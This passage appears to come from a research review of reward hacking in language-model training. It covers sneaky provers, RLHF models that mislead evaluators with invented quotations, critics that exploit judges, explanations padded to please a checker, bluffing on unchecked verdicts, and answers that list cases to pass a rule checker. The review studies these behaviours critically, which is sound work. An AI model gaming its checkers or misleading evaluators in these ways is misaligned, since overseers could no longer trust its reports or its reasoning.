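A run whose verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power produced very different text. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. The solution opens with a long series of unfulfilled promises to define concepts and "introduce some useful notations". It then presents two quantities, N_P and N_Q, adds 300 to 190 to get 385, and gives the answer in dollars. Its symbols, definitions and connectives, such as "hence" and "thus", have nothing to do with anyone's age.

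These examples suggest that the verifier's strength affects the form of the bad reasoning. A very weak verifier allowed empty formality, while a better one that kept learning from its mistakes left the prover little to exploit except single, well-placed errors. The evidence is thin, consisting of a few published samples and one set of GPT-4 ratings, but the pattern fits the expectation that training rewards whatever flaws the verifier misses.

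Training worked with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but not with one as large as the prover. That verifier did not become harder to fool over successive rounds, and the provers it trained were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. They had tuned their settings for only one size, so they can't rule out that poor tuning caused the failures with the smallest and largest verifiers.

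In the range that worked, the verifiers became more robust. The researchers trained separate sneaky provers to attack them and counted the training steps until an attack succeeded, and this number rose over five rounds. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size, but a verifier ten times smaller remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until the last round. The researchers acknowledge that these attacks are far from a complete test.

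### Rewarding only convincingness

One variant is closer to ordinary training against a judge. It has no roles, and the reward is the verifier's score. The prover eventually found wrong solutions that scored well, and the researchers stopped each round when the prover's accuracy dropped below 20%. They then added its right and wrong solutions to the verifier's training data and started another round. Accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, and with some medium-sized verifiers it stopped collapsing within the 8,000 steps they allowed.

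Here, training against the judge was enough by itself to ruin accuracy, even though the judge had learned from correct labels. Retraining it on the prover's latest mistakes held off the collapse, and the training of DeepSeekMath-V2, a later proof-writing system, also updates the verifier as the prover improves. But this fix requires someone to know which solutions are right. Kirchner and colleagues had an answer key for every problem, which a coherence-checking verifier by definition lacks.

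The evidence on whether people also found these solutions convincing comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Ten contractors had a minute to judge each solution. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so their accuracy in later rounds could have risen with practice or fallen with fatigue. Their accuracy on the convincingness-only solutions did not change significantly, which might mean that the solutions did not become more misleading or that practice hid the change.

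The same pilot is the only source for a better-known result, that people found the sneaky solutions harder to judge as training went on. The paper's abstract states this without the caveat that appears later in the text. The main study, with 75 contractors and a random order, covers only the starting model, the helpful prover and the prover trained on correct answers.

### The cost of legibility

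The helpful prover remained less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of about 60% and 80% respectively on school mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a "legibility tax". They thought their figure might be too pessimistic because the same text served as both the model's working and its explanation to the reader, and they proposed using a separate model for the explanation.

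Kim and Lee tried this with small open models. They first trained a solver on correct answers alone, and it reached 57.0% accuracy. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's working so that a verifier could check it, and penalized it for changing the answer. The translated solutions were 56.9% accurate, so almost no accuracy was lost. A version of the original game with the same models reached only 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that the prover in that version had no chance to reason before writing its explanation, which could explain much of its low accuracy.

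Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people, and report only that the text became shorter and better organised. The solver is wrong about 43% of the time, and the translator must keep its answer even then. They therefore reverse the reward when the answer is wrong, so that the translator loses credit for making it convincing. The answer key is available only in training, so the translator has to tell from the solver's working alone that something is wrong.

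A translation may be a sound argument for the answer, but it doesn't show how the solver reached it.

### Persuading people without being right

In the OpenAI experiment, researchers asked for the sneaky solutions. Wen and colleagues were looking for U-Sophistry, which nobody asks for.

The researchers used two tasks. In the first, taken from the reading-comprehension dataset QuALITY, a model reads a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chooses between two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. In the second, taken from the dataset APPS, the model writes a Python program to solve a problem. These problems have 34 tests each on average. The researchers started with Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming, and first trained both to imitate good examples.

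Training used three reward signals in place of human judgment. Two were for the reading task and came from reward models, which predict human ratings. One model was trained on people's ratings of arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. Wen and colleagues chose this rule after seeing that their evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. Its correlation with individual evaluators was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

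Once the model had been trained, 35 people with experience of reading tasks judged the answers and arguments. They had the passage and three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run it on their own tests. The researchers had dismissed candidates who agreed blindly with the model or cheated, and they paid more for correct judgments. Evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

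| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluator error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for the task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, evaluators approved more of the output, although it was hardly more often correct. In the first row, their judgments after training were wrong more often than right. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions can't explain the increase. Laziness can't explain it either, because evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

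Evaluators' written reasons give some idea of how the arguments changed. The model already invented evidence before training, but that evidence was often irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the invented evidence fitted the answer. In one example that Wen and colleagues class as fabrication, the model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with apparent quotations from the passage, including named economists and sums of money. The evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

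In other cases the model picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which is harder to catch. Its arguments also became more consistent. Before training, it might argue for one option at the start and the other at the end, and evaluators noticed. A verifier that checks coherence would also detect this, so training a model against one would remove the clearest warning sign from wrong arguments without correcting them.

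The programs changed in a different way, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators gave up on reading them and relied on a few tests, which the programs passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with an exact reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test, and had people judge the output on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness increased, approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after the original training. On the reading task, the arguments became unconvincing because the reward depended only on the answer, and evaluators often chose "unsure". If the original training was sound, this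 comparison is stronger evidence about the cause than any number of misleading examples.

### The missing passages

The reading experiment by Wen and colleagues probably doesn't show that models learned to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had planned to build on the experiment and began by rerunning its code. They got the same pattern, in which reward rose and accuracy slipped. But each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

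The cause was in the code, which cut each passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it judged that 88.6% of those in the training set no longer contained enough to determine the answer. (Given the full passages, GPT-4o answered 95% of the questions correctly, so it was a reasonable judge of this.) On most questions, then, the model being trained could only guess and defend its guess.

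The reward models received even less information. Their input included the question, the two options and the argument, but no part of the passage. They could not distinguish a real quotation from an invented one, and could score an argument only by how plausible it sounded. The original prompt also asked for the answer before the argument, so no argument could have influenced the answer it defended.

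Chandna and colleagues corrected the setup that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt to distinguish verified quotations from unverified ones. This time accuracy rose along with the reward during training, from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

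The programming task had milder problems. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged the dense style that confused evaluators. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect there.

Their evidence has gaps, several of which they point out. They corrected only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They also say the reward hacking was "entirely due" to text the two models could not see, which is more than their results support. When they kept the new model and prompts but removed the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as it had in the original, so something about the new model or prompts had already removed the decline. They count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy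 falls while the reward rises, but Wen and colleagues' claim required only that approval rise faster than correctness. Testing whether that still happened would require human evaluators.

### The reply and what survives

Wen and colleagues responded in a longer forum version of the critique (2025). They describe the flaws in the reward models as part of the design. Real raters don't have time to check a long document, they argue, so a reward model that isn't given the passage imitates the weak supervision they wanted to study. They add that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that companies with fewer resources than the largest laboratories may have to do the same. They still call the behaviour unintended because they didn't instruct the models to deceive anyone or reward deception as such, but they grant that intention is a matter of degree.

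The defence of the missing passage has some force, because people do approve documents they haven't checked. But Wen and colleagues modelled their setup on earlier debate experiments in which judges without the passage had help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations, and their reward models had neither. The paper also didn't make the limitation clear. Its summary of the training data omits the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the inputs of the model in training, which did receive part of it. Most importantly, the paper presented its training as a standard pipeline, and few developers would knowingly train a model to answer questions about text it cannot see.

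The claim that ordinary RLHF had this effect on the reading task therefore has little support. The corrected run contradicts it for the general reward model. Nobody has rerun the setting with the other reward model, which had the same fault and was also trained on ratings without the passage. The effect sizes also can't be assumed to apply to other systems.

The human measurements still hold, because nothing in the critique suggests that the evaluators weren't misled. The arguments had adapted to reward models that couldn't see the passage, yet they still misled people who could have checked the quotations against it, at least within three minutes. The critique also weakens the programming result less than the other two. However, the reward in that experiment came from running tests rather than reading anyone's reasoning, so the result is more relevant to weak outcome rewards than to verifiers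 that check coherence.

The original and corrected runs fit the selection argument rather well. Cutting the passages made almost nine in ten questions impossible for the model to answer, and restoring them made honest success possible. Restoring them also gave the judge something to check answers against, so the comparison can't show which change mattered more.

Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in production systems trained on feedback from their own users. They question how often it happens when paid annotators give the feedback.

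### Judges that can see the whole problem

A newer experiment avoids the missing information by showing the judge each problem and solution in full. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model supplies the reward. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had no answer key and did not change during training. It gave eight independent verdicts on each solution, and the reward was the share that favoured the solution.

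The reward kept rising, but accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. The judge's verdicts also became less reliable. When the reward came from an answer key instead, accuracy peaked at 77.3%. An even weaker judge led to faster reward hacking. Truncated inputs and instructions to be sneaky can't explain the decline in accuracy, so it is better evidence than the reading task that training can lead a model to exploit a judge of ordinary quality.

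It is weaker evidence about the working itself, because Kenton and colleagues told the judge to decide whether the final answer was correct and measured success the same way. The growing share of accepted wrong answers might have contained empty formalism, single hidden errors like the one in the paint solution, or something else.

Their remedy was to add a critic. The same model, with a different prompt, reads the solution and writes an objection to it, and its reward is the share of the judge's verdicts that go against the solution. With a critic, accuracy peaked about two points higher, at 74.7%, which closes roughly 45% of the gap to training with an answer key. More usefully, the judge's verdicts remained informative and accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps. This persistence matters because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't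 know when to stop training. Slower training may explain some of it, however, because the runs with a critic had a quarter of the learning rate and used only half of each batch for writing solutions.

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a length limit, its objections grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge favoured long criticism. Kenton and colleagues think this probably happens by default. They fixed it by limiting objections to 50–150 words, but this left the critic too little room for some explanations that might have helped the judge. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

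## Training against checkers whose errors are known exactly

Moya and colleagues proved that, in general, nobody can identify a checker's mistakes from its verdicts alone, so an experiment on flawed checkers needs an independent measure of the truth. An answer key provides one for final answers, but reasoning usually has nothing as good. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of judges, which they describe as a stronger reference but not ground truth. The panel would miss any padding that all its members rated highly.

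Several groups avoided this problem in 2026 by choosing tasks in which a program can compute the true value of every output. They damaged the checker in a known way, trained a model against it, and scored the outputs with both the damaged checker and an exact one. The difference between the two scores can then be measured at each step of training, and a control run with the exact checker shows what the same training does without the damage. The drawback is that the tasks are small and artificial.

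### Explaining why a policy blocked a request

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model to explain the decisions of access policies. An access policy is an ordered list of rules that software uses to allow or block requests, such as an AI agent's request to send an email. Each request has ten features, such as the sender's role, the destination and whether the message contains credentials. These can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to work out the policy's decision in every case. The model gets the request, the policy and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences.

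A good explanation cites the features that determined the decision and no others. The researchers formalize this as a minimal sufficient reason. A set of features is sufficient if the decision stays the same however the other features change, and minimal if removing any one feature would make it insufficient.

An invented policy considers whether the sender is staff or an intern, whether the destination is internal or public, and whether the message contains credentials. One rule blocks credentials going to a public address, and another blocks anything an intern sends to a public address. If a staff member tries to send credentials to a public address, the policy blocks the message. The destination and the credentials are together enough to block it whoever the sender is, but neither is enough alone. That pair is the only minimal sufficient reason, so an explanation that also cites the sender's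 role includes an unnecessary feature. If an intern sends the same message, "intern" and "public" form a second minimal sufficient reason, and citing all three features is legitimate. A reader can't tell from the explanation alone whether the sender's role is padding, because that depends on the rules.

The exact reward combines two numbers. Precision (P) is the share of the cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason. Recall (R) is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers, taking whichever reason it covers best. The reward is

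2PR / (P + R)

minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. In the staff member's case, citing the right pair earns 1. Citing all three features earns 0.8, because P is 2/3 and R is 1. Citing only the destination earns 0.67, because P is 1 and R is 1/2.

Arunkumar and colleagues call this score faithfulness, but they mean faithfulness to the policy, not to how the model came to write the explanation.

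### The damaged checkers

The researchers built seven kinds of damaged checker, each wrong in one respect. The sufficiency checker scores how far the cited features settle the decision, but not whether all of them are needed. Researchers who study explanations often use this measure. The recall-only checker rewards covering a minimal sufficient reason and ignores anything extra. The outcome-only checker rewards the right decision whatever the reasons given.

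Three other checkers have less obvious faults. The noisy checker misreads each feature with a fixed probability, recording it as cited when it isn't or as not cited when it is. The outdated checker uses a policy that is missing a rule, and the coarse checker can't distinguish closely related features. The last kind of checker uses a language model.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model with four billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate a teacher model's explanations, which brought it to a true score of 0.731 on policies held back from training. They then trained it for 150 steps against each checker. The selection errors in the table (how often a checker prefers the worse of two explanations) come from an audit on the training policies. Where there were two runs, the table gives both results.

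| Checker used in training | Selection error | Signed gap | True score after training | Features cited, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 → 3.9, 4.0 → 3.8 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 → 7.5, 5.1 → 8.6 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 |
| Noisy, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 | 4.7 → 3.8 |
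| Noisy, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 → 4.3, 3.9 → 4.5 |
| Noisy, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 | 5.1 → 4.5 |
| Outdated policy | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 | 5.0 → 3.3, 4.1 → 4.5 |
| Coarse | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 | 6.2 → 4.2, 4.0 → 5.4 |
| Language model | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | 5.3 → 4.2 |

### Padding that the checker pays for

Under the sufficiency checker, the reported reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to cite more features. An explanation that cites every feature is always sufficient, because no uncited feature is left that could change the decision.

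In one explanation from the end of training, the model cites eight features of an intern's blocked email, including the lack of authentication, the prior violations and the read-only scope. Only three of the eight determine the decision. The sufficiency checker scored this explanation 1.00, while the exact checker scored it 0.55 because its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1. The explanation names two rules and sounds thorough, but a security officer could not tell from it which facts mattered.

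This is measurable pseudo-rigor. The conclusion is right and the explanation supports it, but five of the eight grounds are unnecessary. The control run started from the same model and trained for the same number of steps, but used an exact checker. The true score rose to an average of 0.871, and the number of cited features fell to about four. The exact reward reversed the growth of padding, as the selection argument predicts. This makes it unusually clear that the original checker caused the padding.

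In both sufficiency runs, the explanations' word count fell by about a tenth while the number of features rose, so anyone using length to detect padding would have seen an improvement.

Quality fell less than the comparison with the control suggests. The two padded models ended about 0.2 below the control, but only 0.06 and 0.09 below where they started. Most of the gap comes from the control's improvement.

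A poor final score also isn't evidence of padding. The checker with 15% noise did about as much harm as the sufficiency checker, and the one with 30% noise did slightly more, but neither made the model cite many more features. One explanation from the noisiest run cites two different rules and contradicts itself about what the policy decided. An experimenter with only the true scores could not have distinguished this kind of confusion from padding.

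Models had already learned by imitation to mention irrelevant features. Arunkumar and colleagues cite measurements of models ranging from 14 billion parameters to the frontier. When simply asked to explain such decisions, these models had a precision of about 0.50 to 0.54, meaning that roughly half the features they mentioned were irrelevant. Training then made this habit stronger or weaker, depending on the checker.

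### What the other checkers did

The outcome-only checker almost stopped the model from learning. The prompt contains the decision, so nearly every explanation states it correctly and earns full marks. In 137 of the 150 steps, all the attempts in a group scored the same, so there was no training signal. The true score drifted to 0.714, and the model cited fewer features than before. Here the outcome reward neither produced nor removed padding. But this is a weak test of outcome rewards in general, because the model had no answer to work out and so could not reach a right one through bad reasoning.

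By the end of training, the outdated checker scored explanations 0.31 to 0.38 below their true value, but it still ranked them in nearly the right order, and the model did as well as the controls.

The exact checker uses a fixed program to list the features an explanation cites. In the language-model run, Claude Haiku, a small commercial model, made that list instead, and a program compared it with the true reasons as before. Haiku was not asked whether the cited features mattered or whether the explanation was coherent or convincing. The researchers had informally expected the model to exploit Haiku, because Haiku's scores began well above the true ones, but the audit put its selection error at only 0.090. Training ended at 0.865, level with the controls. This result supports using a language model to read explanations when the true reasons are available for a separate check. However, it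 comes from a single run and is little guide to how a coherence-checking verifier would perform, since that verifier must judge the support itself.

### What survived repetition

Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote their training program and repeated the main comparisons with different settings and a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. In all ten repeat runs, training with the sufficiency checker did harm, by more than two standard errors in seven, and the trained model cited more features than its control. Training with the recall-only checker, which rewards padding by a different formula, did more harm, so the effect isn't specific to the sufficiency measure.

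The size of the harm did not replicate. Compared with the control, the original runs lost 0.218 on average, while the repeats lost between 0.017 and 0.096. The researchers tested whether the difference came from how many parameters they trained, how coarsely they stored the model's weights, or the numerical precision of the trained part, but none of these explained it. Starting ability seemed to matter. Better initial training of Phi raised its control score from 0.672 to 0.764, and the loss under the sufficiency checker grew from an insignificant 0.017 to 0.087. But training the weaker version for longer increased the number of cited features without any measurable loss.

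Before the repeats, the researchers had fitted a formula in which harm is proportional to selection error times the share of steps that provided any learning signal. Optimistic checkers did 2.3 times as much harm per unit of that product as pessimistic ones. The repeats gave a ratio of 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The direction of the difference held, but the constants are useless for forecasting another system.

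They also tested the trained models on real access policies published for cloud software. The padded model still cited nearly everything, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702, but its combined score of 0.779 was the highest of the six models. No difference in that score was statistically reliable. On these policies, citing everything guarantees recall and lowers precision only slightly. Padding can therefore go unnoticed even when the score is exact, though here it was visible in the separate figures for precision and recall.

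These results cover only one family of tasks and only models with about four billion parameters, and several of the original runs were not repeated. The model also explains decisions that somebody else made, so it is unclear whether it would pad its working in the same way while solving a problem itself.

Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional exact checks could repair training with a faulty verifier for sums, which accepted any answer containing a chosen word. They alternated it with an exact verifier. Where accuracy had previously levelled off too low, using the exact verifier at every tenth step was mostly enough to restore progress. Where accuracy had collapsed, this only delayed the collapse, and preventing it took an exact check at every second step. In most cases, however, the model kept using the chosen word and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, which satisfied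 both verifiers.

### Bluff or certificate

Besides padding, a model can exploit a reward that leaves one kind of claim unchecked, which Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study in *Honesty Is a Race*. Suppose a model has to say whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails. A program can test this evidence, which is called a certificate. If it answers "correct", no finite set of tests can confirm it. The reward is b for "correct", without checking, r for a counterexample that works, and zero for one that fails.

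When the function has a bug, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r only if its counterexample works, which happens at rate p, so it earns pr on average. The simplest prediction is therefore that training preserves honest attempts if pr is greater than b.

Let b be 0.6 and p be 0.75, and let a group of eight answers contain four bluffs and four attempts, three of which succeed. If r is 1, an attempt earns 0.75 on average and the group mean is 0.675. Each bluff scores 0.075 below the mean and the average attempt 0.075 above it, so training makes bluffing rarer. If r is 0.7, an attempt earns 0.525 on average and the group mean falls to about 0.56. Each bluff now scores above the mean, so training makes bluffing more common. The model is equally good at finding bugs in both cases, but the ratio pr/b is 1.25 in the first and about 0.88 in the second.

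Their main experiments use small logic puzzles, in which the model decides whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. To show that it doesn't, the model lists everything that does follow, and a program checks the list. To show that the goal follows, the model can give a proof. The researchers deliberately give a reward of b for answering that the goal follows, even without a valid proof, so that this answer corresponds to "correct" in the programming task. They can still check both answers exactly.

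The control was a lottery that ignored the certificate and gave r for the honest verdict at random, with probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The two rewards therefore had the same expected value at the start of training. The table shows how often models trained on the easier puzzles gave the honest verdict, when it was right, at the end of training. Each figure comes from one run, and every run started at about 99%.

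| pr/b at the start | Honest verdicts with the checker (%) | Honest verdicts with the lottery (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | not run |
| 0.80 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.93 | 76, 35 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 85, 68, 78, 83 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| 1.07 | 94, 96 | 87 |
| 3.00 | 100 | 100 |

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven settings, including two code models and a model that could answer "I don't know" to school mathematics problems. No run that started with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as at most 20% honest verdicts. This is a good result for a rule with no fitted constants.

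### Where the simple rule fails

The table shows the first failure. At 0.95 the rule predicts collapse, but all four checked runs survived. The checker rewards only valid certificates, so the model gets better at producing them. Its success rate on fresh puzzles rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which pushed the ratio past 1 before the attempts had disappeared. The paper's title refers to this race between bluffs replacing attempts and attempts improving. On harder puzzles, at 0.92, the attempts improved too late, and the checked runs fell as low as 4% honest before ending at 20–47%.

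The lottery runs also bear on pseudo-rigor, though Bottman and Oblomkov don't discuss it. At ratios of 1.07 and 3.00, the lottery rewarded certificates regardless of their validity, and the model kept writing them by the thousand. Their validity stayed at about 0.77, while under the checker it rose to 0.86 and 0.87. So over 100 steps, a reward that ignored validity removed the incentive to improve it but did not fill the output with fake certificates. This fits the selection argument, since the lottery rewarded empty certificates no more than sound ones.

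The second failure comes from the functions that really are correct. Training on them makes the word "correct" more likely, and this carries over to functions with bugs. To a first approximation, a training step increases honesty only when

p̃r/b > 1 + κ

where p̃ is the success rate on the items where the model still gives both verdicts, and κ is the pull from the items where the unchecked verdict is right. On code, κ was initially close to 1. One code model that started at pr/b = 1.25 therefore went from detecting 66% of bugs to detecting none by step 30, and had climbed back to 39% when training ended. When the researchers removed the correct functions from the training data, κ was zero and the model detected 92% of bugs by step 10. By step 30, however, it was calling every correct function buggy.

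Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily has a similar effect. With pr/b at 3, the two code models found most of the bugs but recognized only 45% and 52% of correct functions as correct, down from 80% and 74%.

Limited ability can't explain this kind of bluffing, because the collapsed models could still tell the cases apart. Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier that used the model's internal activity to separate puzzles by their true answer. When they applied the same classifier to ten collapsed models, it still ranked a random pair of puzzles correctly 92–99% of the time.

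But a bluff isn't necessarily pseudo-rigor, because a bare "correct" contains no reasoning. On the logic puzzles a bluff might come with a bogus proof, but the reward is the same for an invalid proof as for a missing one, and the honesty figures don't separate the two. The experiments show how a reward can teach a model a related fault, asserting what it can't support. They used models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, with a single run for each code setting.

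Bottman and Oblomkov's remedy is to reward valid certificates generously at first and reduce the reward once the model has improved. On the harder puzzles, a model trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at the same reward that had brought the others down to between 4% and 15%.

### Two runs that differed only in the checker

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) examines a checker whose fault is easy to overlook. The model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to find a short rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Because logically equivalent rules can take many forms, a checker usually applies the proposed rule to the given trains and tests whether it labels them correctly.

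A list such as "Train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound" also passes this test because it labels the given trains correctly, even though it contains no rule. Helff and colleagues detect such lists by renaming the trains and their cars while leaving colours and other attributes unchanged. The red-car rule still works after the renaming, but the list fails because it uses the old names.

They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, for about 500 steps. One copy was rewarded on the original trains and the other on the renamed ones, with everything else the same. When the model was rewarded on the original trains, its scores on both sets rose together until about step 250. Then its score on the original trains kept rising while its score on the renamed ones levelled off, because it had learned to pass without finding a rule. By the end, the two scores were about 3.5 points apart on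 a ten-point scale. When the model was rewarded on the renamed trains, the gap stayed near zero.

This is about as direct a causal comparison as training experiments get, although each condition has only one run. The checker at fault was a program, not a judge of style or coherence. It applied its criterion without error, but the criterion was too weak.

Helff and colleagues also tested finished models on 1,000 such problems. GPT-5 nano passed the ordinary check with a shortcut on 368 of them, including 184 of the 250 hardest. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which the researchers presume OpenAI did not train with automatic checks of this kind, used no shortcuts. Across all models, 458 shortcuts were on problems from the ten harder difficulty levels and 40 were on problems from the ten easier ones.

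That pattern is consistent with models faking what they can't do, but difficulty alone doesn't explain it. Olmo-3 32B was about as bad as GPT-5 nano at finding real rules on the harder half of the problems, yet it never used a shortcut. Its developers did train it with automatic checks, so the paper's claim that shortcuts separate models with such training from those without doesn't fully hold. Olmo-3.1, which had more of the same training, used 13 shortcuts.

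Most of these shortcuts can't be called decorative reasoning on the evidence given. A plain list is presented as a list, and removing any entry would make the answer fail. One answer from GPT-5 comes closer to decorative reasoning. It is written as a general rule that any train T is eastbound if it meets certain conditions, but the conditions are that T contains this particular car, or that one, and so on through the list. The variable and the logical connectives suggest that the answer generalizes, but it only lists cases.

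Helff and colleagues take this as a sign that training rewards concealment as well as cheating. Their set-up gives little support for that, since a disguised list earns no more reward than a plain one. The model was asked for a rule and may have just kept to that form. Helff and colleagues give examples of both kinds but don't count them, so it is unclear how common the disguised kind is or whether either training run produced it.

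Because the renaming test preserves the attributes, it would wrongly accept a "rule" that identifies each eastbound train by a unique combination of colour, length and load. Such a rule is still a list of individual trains, but it would look even more like a discovery.

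## What experts find when they read correct answers closely

A program can check whether a two-sentence explanation of an access policy cites the right facts, but it can't do the same for a page of competition mathematics in ordinary prose, so someone has to read it. Several groups have read or graded solutions that end in the right answer. If outcome rewards are the main cause of pseudo-rigor, training on answers alone should make flawed derivations more common, and a grader that reads the derivation should make them rarer. The main hypothesis predicts that such a grader, at least when it is weak, will make them more common.

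### Six ways to be right for the wrong reason

Mang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on final answers only, then collected four of its attempts at each of 170 mathematics problems, 680 solutions in all. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, drafted a list of ways that bad reasoning had led to a right answer. Four doctoral students then read the solutions and refined the list to six types.

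| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero, and it happens not to be | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the correct result after steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
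| Unverified assumptions | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Gets x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

One solution contains three of the six. The problem asks for every pair of functions f and g, from the positive integers to themselves, that satisfies an equation that applies both repeatedly. The only such pair is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. The model tries two simple pairs, and both fail. It then writes that it will take a different approach and gives the correct pair, which is the miracle step because nothing earlier suggests that pair. It tests the pair only at n = 1 before presenting it as a solution.

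The last part of the model's answer is meant to show that no other pair works. With g(n) = 1, the equation reduces to f(f(n)) + 1 = f(n + 1), which f(n) = n satisfies. But the model squares f(n) instead of applying f twice, and gets n² + 1 = n + 1. This isn't true for all n, which would mean that the model's pair is not a solution, yet the model concludes that it is the only one.

That last argument is a clear case of pseudo-rigor, since it has the form of a uniqueness proof but doesn't support uniqueness. Much of the table shows honest mistakes, such as a sign error that happens not to affect the answer, or valid steps with a missing condition, such as dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero. Counts of right answers with flawed reasoning therefore overstate how much pseudo-rigor there is.

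Stronger models make such errors too. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions on which every correct answer from their small model had rested on flawed reasoning, and gave them to four leading models of September 2025. Human readers found flaws in the reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because the questions were selected this way, these rates are a poor guide to ordinary problems. o4-mini's solutions were also sometimes too terse for readers to assess. Some of the flaws were plain oversights. For example, in a problem about two rectangles with four corners on one line, all four models ignored the other possible orders of those corners.

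### Open search and disguised guesses

Ren and colleagues ask whether a solution used the skill that the problem was meant to test. They count a correct answer as a solution hack if a shortcut replaces an essential step and bypasses that skill, and the reasoning fails to establish the answer. A legitimate method doesn't bypass the skill just because it differs from the reference solution.

In Ren and colleagues' main example from mathematics, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, got about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied runs of primes until a product matched. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because it replaces the number theory they expected with a search.

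The example may well be a poor test of number theory, but it isn't pseudo-rigor. The model described its search openly, and every step contributed to the result. The argument is even conclusive, because a number has only one prime factorization, so no other six primes could have the same product. The example probably doesn't meet their own third test.

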